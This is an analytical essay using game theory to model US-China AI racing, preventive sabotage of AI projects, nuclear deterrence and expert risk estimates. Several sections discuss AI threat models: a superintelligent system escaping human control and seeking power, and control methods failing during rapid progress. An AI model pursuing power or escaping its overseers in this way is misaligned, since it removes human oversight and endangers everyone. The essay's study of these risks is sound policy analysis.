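Most estimates put China months behind the American frontier. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, quoted in the Washington Examiner, says people used to accept a figure of about seven months. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. TaiwanPlus' *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race* reports the company's claim that K3 rivals leading American models in coding and general reasoning at lower cost. A company's claims about its own product are weak evidence of parity. But open release also shortens the lag for other countries, because they can use the model without learning to build one.

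A follower can catch up faster by training its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, or by stealing the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale on which only the highest level would withstand a determined effort by a well-resourced state. In 2025 they placed AI companies at level two or three and doubted that any quick fix would raise them to four or five. One successful theft could erase a lead in models overnight, if the thief could run and improve the stolen model.

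Cyber capability could also strengthen a lead. Better AI might help a company find and fix weaknesses in its defences, or help a state break into its rival's projects and slow them down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

A state that steals an AI model does not also get the computers to run it. Alperovitch considers computing power the most important input to winning. If he is right, a state with many more chips could run many more copies of an equally good system and get more research out of them. Its lead in computing power might then still matter after its lead in models had disappeared. This is probably the best reply to the argument from theft.

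CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* predicts that China will reach advanced AI "sooner or later, probably within a handful of years", whatever the United States does to prevent it. This is evidence against permanent dominance, but much weaker evidence against temporary dominance, since a state with a decisive weapon might need only a few months to use it.

China may also have a different goal. In testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and instead see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. Brookings describes programmes to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government. If the benefits come from use across an economy, reaching AGI first matters less, and Beijing's k may be small. But Brookings also notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted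 AI for both attack and defence, so Chinese interest in ordinary applications might not reassure Washington.

### Could a lead suddenly widen?

A lead measured in months is a poor guide to military power unless we also know how fast AI is improving. If a measure of capability doubles every year, a seven-month lead makes the leader's system 1.5 times as capable as its rival's by that measure. The same lead makes it 3.4 times as capable if the doubling time is four months, and 128 times if it is one month. These doubling times are illustrative, but they show how a rival could stay the same number of months behind and still fall dangerously far behind in capability.

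The most likely cause of such an acceleration is AI that does AI research. A system finds a better way to train its successor, the successor finds a still better one, and progress speeds up. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and expected it to contribute more and more to the pace of innovation. He also thought such systems would make cyber warfare much easier.

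Faster research does not automatically favour the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to diminishing returns from adding computing power and data, which make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Better algorithms might escape those limits and speed up the search for further improvements, but those improvements could also become harder to find with each round. If both countries automate their research and the follower keeps learning from the leader, progress could be very fast without producing a large gap. The paper does not resolve this uncertainty, which is central to whether a small lead today could become decisive.

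It is also unclear how large the gap needs to be. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, a state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who have studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it rather unlikely that states could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. For example, a state that needs many drones must still manufacture them, and robotics has improved comparatively slowly.

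Delay in producing a weapon gives the rival time to respond. Suppose the leader's AI designs a new weapon that takes 24 months to produce, and the rival reaches the same level of AI after seven months. The rival then has 17 months to use equally good AI to work on countermeasures before the weapon enters service.

A sudden jump would also endanger the winner. Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control of the system is highest during the extremely rapid progress needed for dominance. A state that lost control would not gain dominance. If the winner keeps control with a probability of 0.6, and both states do equally badly when it loses control, the gain from racing against a racing rival in the running example falls from 2 to 1.2.

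### Nuclear retaliation

A state that can destroy some of its enemy's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the enemy's AI is. For this reason, James Fearon, a political scientist and another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power conquer another. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States. The United States has more warheads, soldiers and wealth, but it has not been able to invade North Korea safely or force it to stop developing nuclear weapons. That would remain true even if AI made the United States several times richer.

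Fearon sees two ways AGI could remove this protection. One is by enabling a first strike that destroys the rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as intended in an operation nobody could rehearse under real conditions.

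An attack must be almost perfectly reliable to destroy all of a rival's retaliatory weapons. If a state has 100 weapons it could use to retaliate, and an attack has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attack has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each weapon. The target could make this harder by adding decoys.

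Such calculations assume that the weapons fail independently. A cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders could disable many of them at once. Fearon replies that a state can cut its nuclear systems off from outside networks more thoroughly than it does now. He also expects such an attack to work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons physically or overthrow the government.

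The other way is a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks this would be even harder to build, because a rival could overwhelm it with decoys and missiles that change course, or avoid it. Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence. A desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance.

Fearon draws on a 2023 book by Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be beyond any computer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried, writing that AI could make it much easier to locate missiles and submarines, and that the mere impression that a rival has this ability could undermine deterrence. Their concern is compatible with Fearon's argument, since AI could make a first strike seem more promising without making it reliable.

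Much of Fearon's case depends on the defender having time to adapt. He accepts that AGI might weaken a state's ability to retaliate with its present forces, and that the state would then have to change them, at some cost and risk. If AI advanced suddenly, the state might not have time to do so. His argument also applies mainly to well-protected nuclear forces, and it gives a country without nuclear weapons little reason to feel safe.

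A lead can also be worth having even if it can't defeat a nuclear deterrent. Fearon allows that the first state to use AGI in targeting might be able to seize territory that its rival would not risk a nuclear war to defend. He mentions that China might try to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that comes second could therefore keep its independence but still lose something important, which would put B somewhere between subjugation and comfort.

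### How likely would dominance have to be?

Fear of dominance can govern a government's choice even if the government is not convinced that an AI lead would be decisive. Suppose that coming second is worth −6 if the winner can dominate and 8 if it cannot. If the probability of dominance is D, second place is worth 8 − 14D on average, and the expected gap between first and second place is 2 + 14D. With x = 0.25 and c = 1, a prisoner's dilemma requires a gap above 4, so D needs to exceed only about 14 per cent. With c = 3, the gap must be above 12, so D must exceed about 71 per cent.

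The odds of winning the race matter just as much. Suppose c = 1. If a state that holds back alone is certain to lose (x = 0), any chance of dominance produces a prisoner's dilemma. If racing improves its chances of winning by only 5 percentage points (x = 0.45), even certain dominance doesn't produce one, because the gap would be 16 and it would have to exceed 20.

If a sudden jump, a lasting lead and a way past nuclear retaliation were independent and each had an even chance, all three would occur together one time in eight. That is just below the one in seven needed when c = 1. But they are unlikely to be independent, since a sudden jump would make the other two easier. If a jump raised the chance of each of the others to 70 per cent, the combined probability would be about one in four. Someone who doubts each of the three could still have enough reason to race, unless the shared danger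 is large.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also adjust the payoffs, starting from T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, a prisoner's dilemma that represents the view of those who favour racing. They lower P to 1 because a race is dangerous, and T to 3 because first place may not bring dominance. T then equals R, which puts the game on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Racing is now never worse than holding back, but it is better only if the rival also races, so a wary government could still choose it. However, they leave S unchanged. If winning is less decisive, losing should be less terrible, and a higher S would weaken the motive to race against a racing rival.

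Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that a false belief about what AGI can do may affect stability as much as the truth. With x = 0.25 and c = 1, for example, raising a government's estimate of the chance of dominance from one in ten to one in five changes its game from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

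## When does fear of dominance lead to attack or sabotage?

A government that fears a rival's project can also try to stop it, for example by damaging its computers through a cyberattack, cutting off their power or bombing a data centre. This option matters most to a state that expects to lose the race. If it is so far behind that it would almost certainly come second anyway, racing barely improves its odds, and its k is close to zero. But it may still dread second place enough to attack the leader.

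Political scientists have long found such attacks puzzling, because fighting destroys things that both sides want, so some deal should leave both better off than a war would. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why states might still fail to make that deal. The first is that states hide their strength and resolve and have an incentive to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, in which neither state can trust the other to keep the deal once the other would gain by breaking it. In Fearon's version of this problem, each state understands the other's motives perfectly, and those motives don't have to change for the deal to fail.

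### A promise that the stronger side can break

Fear of dominance can lead to attack when a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future power. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer such a promise to fighting, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The declining state may therefore start a preventive war, attacking while it still can.

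Suppose two states divide something worth 1 every year, such as territory or trade. The rising state has a 0.4 chance of winning a war today, but will have a 0.8 chance next year. A war permanently destroys a fifth of the yearly value, and the winner takes the rest.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year. If it waits, the rising state can later expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year from a war and will accept no less in a settlement, so the declining state will get at most 0.36 a year.

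Both states would do better with an equal split than by fighting today. The declining state would get 0.5 instead of 0.48, and the rising state 0.5 instead of 0.32. But next year the rising state could get 0.64 by threatening war, so it would not keep to the equal split. The declining state foresees this, so it attacks today.

Powell (2006) restates Fearon's model of preventive war as an inequality. If both states value the future almost as much as the present, the declining state is sure to attack when

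Δ(1 − w) > w.

Here Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and w is the share of the value that a war destroys. (Powell writes d for w.) In the example, Δ is 0.4 and w is 0.2, so the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.2. The declining state gains the difference, 0.12, each year by fighting now.

| Share of the value that war destroys | Change in the odds needed for an attack |
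|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 |
| 20% | More than 25 |
| 33% | More than 50 |
| 50% or more | No change is large enough |

The last row rules out preventive war between nuclear powers only if war is as destructive after the shift as before. A decisive lead in AI might make a later war less destructive. Suppose a war today would destroy half the value at stake and each side is equally likely to win, but the leader will soon be able to win without losses. The weaker state can expect 0.25 from fighting now and nothing from waiting, so it fights. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) similarly suggest that a state could accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to its existence. But the model leaves out the possibility that a country could lose far more in a nuclear war than whatever it was fighting over.

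The speed of the shift matters because a rising state can compensate its rival only while it is still weak. Suppose each state values a benefit a tenth less for every year it is delayed. If the shift comes next year, the declining state can get at most the whole value this year and 0.36 a year afterwards. Weighted for delay, that averages 0.42 a year, which is less than the 0.48 it would get by attacking. If the rising state's odds improve evenly over four years instead, it can concede everything during those four years. This raises the declining state's average to 0.58, so it does not attack.

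### When is sabotage worth the risk?

Unlike a state fighting over territory, a state that sabotages an AI project wants to prevent a future loss and may not seize anything. The games that Patell and Guest analyse fit this case better. In these games, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and only that state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It signals restraint, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the state gains its advantage and chooses whether to "trample" the rival, meaning to use the advantage against the rival's survival as a sovereign country.

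The rival loses F if it attacks and V if it waits and is trampled, where V is larger than F. (Patell and Guest write c and V_B.) It loses nothing if it waits and the leader leaves it alone. If it thinks the chance of being trampled is h, it expects to lose hV on average by waiting, so it attacks when h exceeds F/V. With F = 10 and V = 100, it attacks if it thinks that chance is above one in ten.

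Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained state may turn aggressive before its advantage arrives, because new leaders take over or the old ones change their aims. Even a sincere promise might then fail to prevent an attack. In their games, spending money in advance to show goodwill does not help, because an aggressive state would also spend it to avoid being attacked. A penalty that falls only on a state that tramples its rival can help if it is at least as large as the gains from dominance. In their appendix on changing motives, they overlook that such a penalty would also restrain a state that had turned aggressive. The danger returns only if the new leaders value dominance more than avoiding the penalty.

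In these games an attack always removes the danger, but real sabotage can fail. If sabotage works with probability s, and failure leaves the danger unchanged, the rival attacks when shV > F. With V = 100, the chance of being trampled must exceed the following levels for the rival to attack.

| Cost of the attack (F) | Certain to succeed | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds one time in four |
|---|---|---|---|
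| 2, such as a covert cyberattack | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 10, such as a limited air strike | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 50, such as a major war | 50% | Never worth it | Never worth it |

A failed attack could also make the leader more hostile. Suppose F = 10, s = 0.5 and h = 0.3. The rival's expected loss is 30 if it waits and 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 if it attacks, so it attacks. If a failed attack made trampling certain, the expected loss from attacking would rise to 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60, and the rival would wait.

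In practice, h combines several probabilities. Patell and Guest note that America's adversaries may doubt that AI can bring decisive dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that it would use it against them. If a government puts the first two at 50 per cent each and the third at 20 per cent, h is only 5 per cent. According to the table, an h of 5 per cent would justify a covert attack that had at least an even chance of success, but not an air strike.

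In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups ways of averting attacks on AI projects into protection, threats of punishment and reassurance. Protection lowers s, punishment raises F and reassurance lowers h. Punishment works poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection that takes time gives a rival a reason to attack before it is complete, for example if a state announces that it will move its data centres underground within a year.

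### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think fear of a rival's dominance could lead to sabotage. They describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the bid. The idea is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. They argue that AI powers are already in this situation because sabotage is relatively easy, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They add that a rival's loss of control over its AI would endanger everyone, which gives states a further motive for sabotage.

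The threat of sabotage can make mutual restraint an equilibrium in the running example. In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1, a state gets 7 by racing alone and 6 from mutual restraint. Suppose that if it races alone, its rival successfully sabotages the project with probability s, which reduces its payoff to 3. Racing alone is then worth 7 − 4s on average, which is less than 6 if s is above one quarter. In that case, if the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt.

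A threat of sabotage deters a state only if its rival is willing to carry out the threat and will leave a restrained project alone. If a state expects sabotage whatever it does, it gains nothing by holding back. Both governments therefore need to agree, at least roughly, on what counts as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear how sabotage would escalate and build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

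Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the basic threat is not credible short of using nuclear weapons. The inequality shows why this objection is serious. Covert cyberattacks carry little risk for the attacker, but they may only delay a project that has backups and spare computers. Bombing might do more damage, but if the target is in a nuclear power's territory, it could start a war that does far more harm than the bombing prevents. A state may have no method that is both safe enough and effective enough.

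The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack it would almost certainly notice. A state that threatens sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, based on evidence about what the rival's computers are doing. If it acts too early, it may start an unnecessary conflict, and if it acts too late, the threat is useless.

Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience, including the ability to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Resilience would reduce V, because a country that could survive its rival's lead would have less to gain from a preventive attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claim in later work that states cannot trust their rivals with superintelligence,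 and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering whether a leader could earn that trust.

### Sabotage without a coming shift

States attack preventively because of what they expect to happen later, but sabotage can be the best choice even in a game played only once. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both choose sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth.

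In a hypothetical example, two states each grow by 4 if neither sabotages the other. Sabotage reduces the attacker's growth by 1 and the victim's by 3. A state that cares only about its own growth would not sabotage its rival, because it would lose 1 and gain nothing. But if each state subtracts half of its rival's growth from its own when it judges an outcome, one-sided sabotage raises the attacker's score from 2 to 2.5.

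| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **State cooperates** | 2 | −0.5 |
| **State sabotages** | 2.5 | 0 |

Each state now does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, and both end up with no growth. The motive here is rivalry itself, and neither state needs to be close to dominance. A promise to behave well after winning would not solve the problem, because each state gains from sabotage immediately.

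Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, and finds that each makes competition less stable. Fearon's example of two gunslingers suggests one reason why repeated play does not help, even though states that expect to meet again can punish cheating. Each gunslinger prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on punishing such an attack later, because he may not survive it.

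The advantage of attacking first can prevent a peaceful deal even if neither side is growing stronger. Suppose each state would have a 70% chance of winning a war if it attacked first, and would lose the equivalent of 10% of the total at stake by fighting. Each can expect 60% from a surprise attack, so a peaceful division would have to give each at least 60%. That adds up to 120%, so no division can satisfy both. AI could create this problem if it gave an advantage to the side that launched the first cyberattack.

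In the final version of Root's model, shared dangers that build up over time, including misuse and AI that does not follow human intentions, can create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Fear of dominance therefore does not always lead to sabotage, even in a model where sabotage was initially the best choice.

### Why a faster race can bring the attack forward

A preventive war, unlike the race in a prisoner's dilemma, can begin even if neither state wants to race. The leader may have no plans to dominate anyone and the weaker state may want only to be safe, but the weaker state cannot be sure how the leader will behave later. The danger of attack is greatest shortly before the shift in power. When the leader is years from success, its project may still fail, so the weaker state has less reason to attack. Once the leader is dominant, an attack may be hopeless.

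A faster race can lead the weaker state to attack rather than wait. Suppose the weaker state loses 10 by attacking, and an attack is certain to succeed at any time before the leader reaches its goal. If the leader reaches it, the weaker state expects to lose 40. Each year, the leader's project has a 25 per cent chance of failing on its own, which would make an attack unnecessary.

If the leader has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding this year, the weaker state can wait and attack at the end of the year if the project is still running. With a loss of 40 if the leader succeeds, a loss of 10 from attacking, and a 70 per cent chance that the project is still running, the expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 9. This is less than the loss of 10 from attacking now. If racing doubles the leader's chance of success to 10 per cent, and the chance that the project is still running falls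 to 65 per cent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.1 × 40 + 0.65 × 10 = 10.5, so the weaker state attacks at once. The leader has made itself less safe by speeding up, although its intentions have not changed.

Two contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the greater danger, because states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. A faster race would shorten the period in which an attack is tempting but make the weaker state more anxious to act during it. Transparency could help if the leader was still far from dominance, but could provoke an attack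 if dominance was near.

Researchers also disagree about how likely such a war is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state develops it, mainly because of commitment problems. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider preventive conflict likely, and place a 2025 article by Burdette and others at the opposite extreme.

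### Why were attacks on nuclear programmes rare?

Nuclear weapons created a similar temptation, because a state that acquired them would soon be much harder to threaten. In the late 1940s, while only the United States had the bomb, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that it threaten the Soviet Union with war. American officials later considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues cite these episodes as precedents for preventive action against AI, but neither led to an attack.

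Some states have attacked a rival's nuclear program. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But all nine countries that now have nuclear weapons built them without suffering a preventive attack. If large shifts in power make such attacks attractive, we need to explain why none of these nine was attacked.

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to build weapons, and that a threat of attack can influence those decisions. If a rival can see a weapons programme and is willing to attack it, the state does better not to start one. Neither the shift nor the attack then happens, so a threat that worked leaves little trace in the historical record.

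Secrecy changes this result, because if the rival attacked only when it had proof, a state could build weapons in secret and reveal them when it was too late to respond. The rival may therefore attack on suspicion. If attacking would do the rival 10 units of harm and a hidden bomb would do it 40, attacking is worthwhile once the probability of a hidden programme exceeds 25 per cent. If attacking would do it only 4 units of harm, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to wage it against a country that is not arming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which the United States found no active nuclear weapons programme.

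In other cases, governments hold back because a war would do too much damage. In 1964 China was far weaker than the United States and would remain so for years after its first nuclear test, so the immediate shift in power was small compared with the likely damage. A government facing such a rival may decide not to attack even when it can see the programme clearly.

AI resembles a hidden nuclear programme in that outsiders cannot easily tell what is running inside a large data centre, even though the centre itself is hard to conceal. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, note that the military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical. A rival could therefore mistake a commercial project for a bid for dominance, or the reverse. This is a reason to expect more attacks based on suspicion than nuclear history alone would suggest.

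Open attacks are probably less likely between the United States and China, because each could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq, Syria and Iran did not have. Covert sabotage is more likely than open attack between nuclear powers because the attacker can hope to avoid a war. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and was discovered in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the damaged machines and went on to install thousands more.

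## What does fear of losing control of AI do to the payoffs?

A government that fears what its rival will do with powerful AI may also fear what the AI itself will do. Katzke and Futerman use "loss of control" to mean losing the ability to meaningfully constrain a superintelligent system, even when it acts in ways nobody intended. Its makers might specify its goals badly, or training might give it different goals from the ones they specified. Power is useful for almost any goal, so such a system might seek power even if its goals looked harmless.

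*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state with a decisive lead could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but that a superintelligence beyond human control might take that place instead. Both states would then lose the race.

In the running example, this fear raises c. Suppose each government thinks that a race by either state brings a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would lower its own state's payoff by 40. Then c = 0.1 × 40 = 4, and the payoffs are as follows, with the state's own payoff first.

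| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival restrains, the state gets 4 points by racing and 6 by restraining, so it is no longer tempted to race alone. If the rival races, the state still does better by racing, with 2 points instead of 0. With R = 6, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, this is a stag hunt, and its two equilibria are mutual restraint and mutual racing.

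Mutual racing now leaves each state 4 points worse off than mutual restraint, up from 1 point when c was 1. Greater fear has made mutual restraint stable, but mutual racing is no less stable than before. Two governments terrified of AI can still race to build it, because even if c were 40, a state facing a racing rival would get −34 by racing and −36 by restraining itself.

Fear of dominance can cancel this effect. If the government also expects subjugation and sets B at −6, k rises to 4. The loss from catastrophe then equals the gain from racing, which puts the game on the border between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma.

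### Can superintelligence be decisive without being dangerous?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes it dangerous to build. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. So if superintelligence would be decisive, losing control of it would be as harmful as possible.

They think the same assumption makes losing control more likely, because a decisive lead requires extremely rapid progress. Methods that controlled a weaker system might fail on one many times more capable, and engineers would have little time to invent new ones.

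A leader could in principle pull ahead slowly, which would give it more time to make its system safe. Katzke and Futerman think a slow approach is less likely to produce a decisive lead, because rivals would have time to catch up, steal the research or attack.

In the running example, Katzke and Futerman's argument means that k and c tend to rise together. But even if c grows faster than k, c may still be smaller, in which case the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so we cannot conclude from their argument alone that c exceeds k.

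They add two other dangers, which affect the payoffs differently. One is a war over the project, which is already part of c. The other is that the few people who control a superintelligence could overthrow their own government, which would make winning less attractive. If this lowered A from 10 to 6, k would fall from 2 to 1. However, a leader who expected to be among those few might value A more highly.

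The stag hunt argument for restraint is strongest if governments want only to survive. In this game, mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so a state that already feels secure gains nothing by building it alone. Any serious chance of losing control is then enough to deter that state, provided it is confident that its rival will hold back.

A state that values dominance for its own sake is harder to deter. Suppose it values dominance at 1, a world without superintelligence at 0 and loss of control at −C. C is the full loss if control is lost, whereas c is already multiplied by the chance of losing it. Building alone is worthwhile if that chance is below 1/(1 + C). This threshold is 20 per cent if C = 4, 10 per cent if C = 9 and 1 per cent if C = 99.

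Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that cares about survival builds superintelligence anyway. The United States is about to develop it and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If the United States considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it builds, because waiting carries twice the risk.

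The result depends on both assumptions in the example. Washington would wait if it were sure that China would hold back, because waiting would then carry no risk. It might also wait if it considered extinction worse than subjugation. Suppose subjugation is a loss of 1, extinction is a loss of E, and the Chinese project also has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. The expected loss is then 0.1E from building and 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1E) from waiting, so waiting is better when E is above 2.25.

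The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of this view when discussing whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as preferring Nazi slavery to any chance of ending mankind. In their stag hunt, governments need not share his view, because concern for national survival is enough.

The payoff table in their December 2024 text does not match the game they describe. If the first number in each cell belongs to the player choosing the row, as is usual, a state gets 10 from mutual cooperation, 2 from cooperating alone, 1 from mutual defection and 0 from defecting alone. Cooperation is then best whatever the other state does, so the game is harmony. Swapping the numbers in the two cells where only one state cooperates gives R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which is the stag hunt in their text. The mistake matters because in harmony neither state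 would need reassurance about the other, and much of their paper is about providing it.

### How bad would losing control have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between two states to challenge the argument, made by opponents of a moratorium on superintelligence, that a state would only hurt itself by stopping. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely.

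Each state in the model either pauses or races. A state that pauses has a safety level s of 1, and a state that races has a safety level of 0.85. As in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be much greater than the value of winning. If a state wins with probability p and its rival's safety level is s′, the state's expected payoff is

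p[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p)[s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

The value of p depends on the capability gap between the states, on who races, and on a parameter σ, which measures how much luck affects the race. When σ is low, a small advantage is usually enough to win. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the formula doesn't include that uncertainty, because one of the states always wins.

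Suppose the states are equally capable, second place is worth nothing (W = 1) and σ = 0.1. A state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time. Its chance of a safe win is therefore 0.82 × 0.85, or 69.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if both pause. Racing alone thus raises its chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points but carries a 12.3 per cent chance of catastrophe. It is worthwhile only if C is below 0.195/0.123, or about 1.6.

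If the rival races, a state that pauses still wins 18.2 per cent of the time, and its wins are always safe. Racing as well raises its chance of a safe win by 24.3 points, to 42.5 per cent, but also raises the chance of catastrophe by about 2.74 points, from 12.3 to 15 per cent. Pausing is therefore the better response to a racing rival if C is above about 8.9.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | R | T | P | S | Game |
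|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In their fourth "world", Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it, which can happen only when one state is more capable than the other. For equally capable states, the two thresholds in their appendix simplify as follows, where b = (1 − s)/σ.

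- Mutual restraint is stable if C is at least W(1 − e⁻ᵇ)/[2(1 − s)] − 1.
- Restraint is best whatever the rival does if C is at least sW(eᵇ − 1)/[2(1 − s)] − 1.

A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds. So does more luck, because racing then improves a state's odds by less.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Luck (σ) | Racing is the only equilibrium if C is below | Restraint is best whatever the rival does if C is above |
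|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

These thresholds are low if C represents human extinction. A government that accepted the model and considered extinction ten times as bad as winning is good would pause even without an agreement. No government with a leading AI industry has paused. Officials may think the danger is smaller than the model assumes, or may never have compared the payoffs this way.

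In the running example, by contrast, no amount of danger makes restraint the best reply to a racing rival. The difference comes from what each model assumes about the loser. In the RAND model, one reckless project endangers both states even if the careful state wins. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the race ends when somebody wins, so a careful winner prevents the disaster. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that in reality a loser might keep going and build a dangerous system later. The best reply therefore depends heavily on how the risks from separate projects combine.

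Their model also uses "moratorium" in an unusual sense, because if both states pause, one of them still wins, and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. Suppose instead that a state that pauses builds nothing, and that both states value a world without superintelligence at 0.5, the same as an even chance of winning or losing. With W = 1, a state that races alone is then certain to win and gets 0.85 − 0.15C, which is more than the 0.5 it would get if both paused, as long as C is below about 2.3. If its rival races, it gets −0.15C by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C by racing. Racing is better by 0.425 however large C is, so harmony is no longer possible. When C is above about 2.3, the game is a stag hunt, in which a moratorium is stable if both states keep to it, but neither would keep to it alone.

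### Where does the 15 per cent risk come from?

Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent chance of catastrophe on surveys of experts. They note that median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. In surveys covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents to an older survey put the combined chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 per cent. Their figure of 15 per cent lies between these estimates but does not follow from any of them.

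The survey estimates may also be unsuitable because they cover how advanced AI might turn out overall, while the model requires the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. If careful development would still carry a 10 per cent risk, an overall risk of 15 per cent would mean that racing adds only 5 percentage points.

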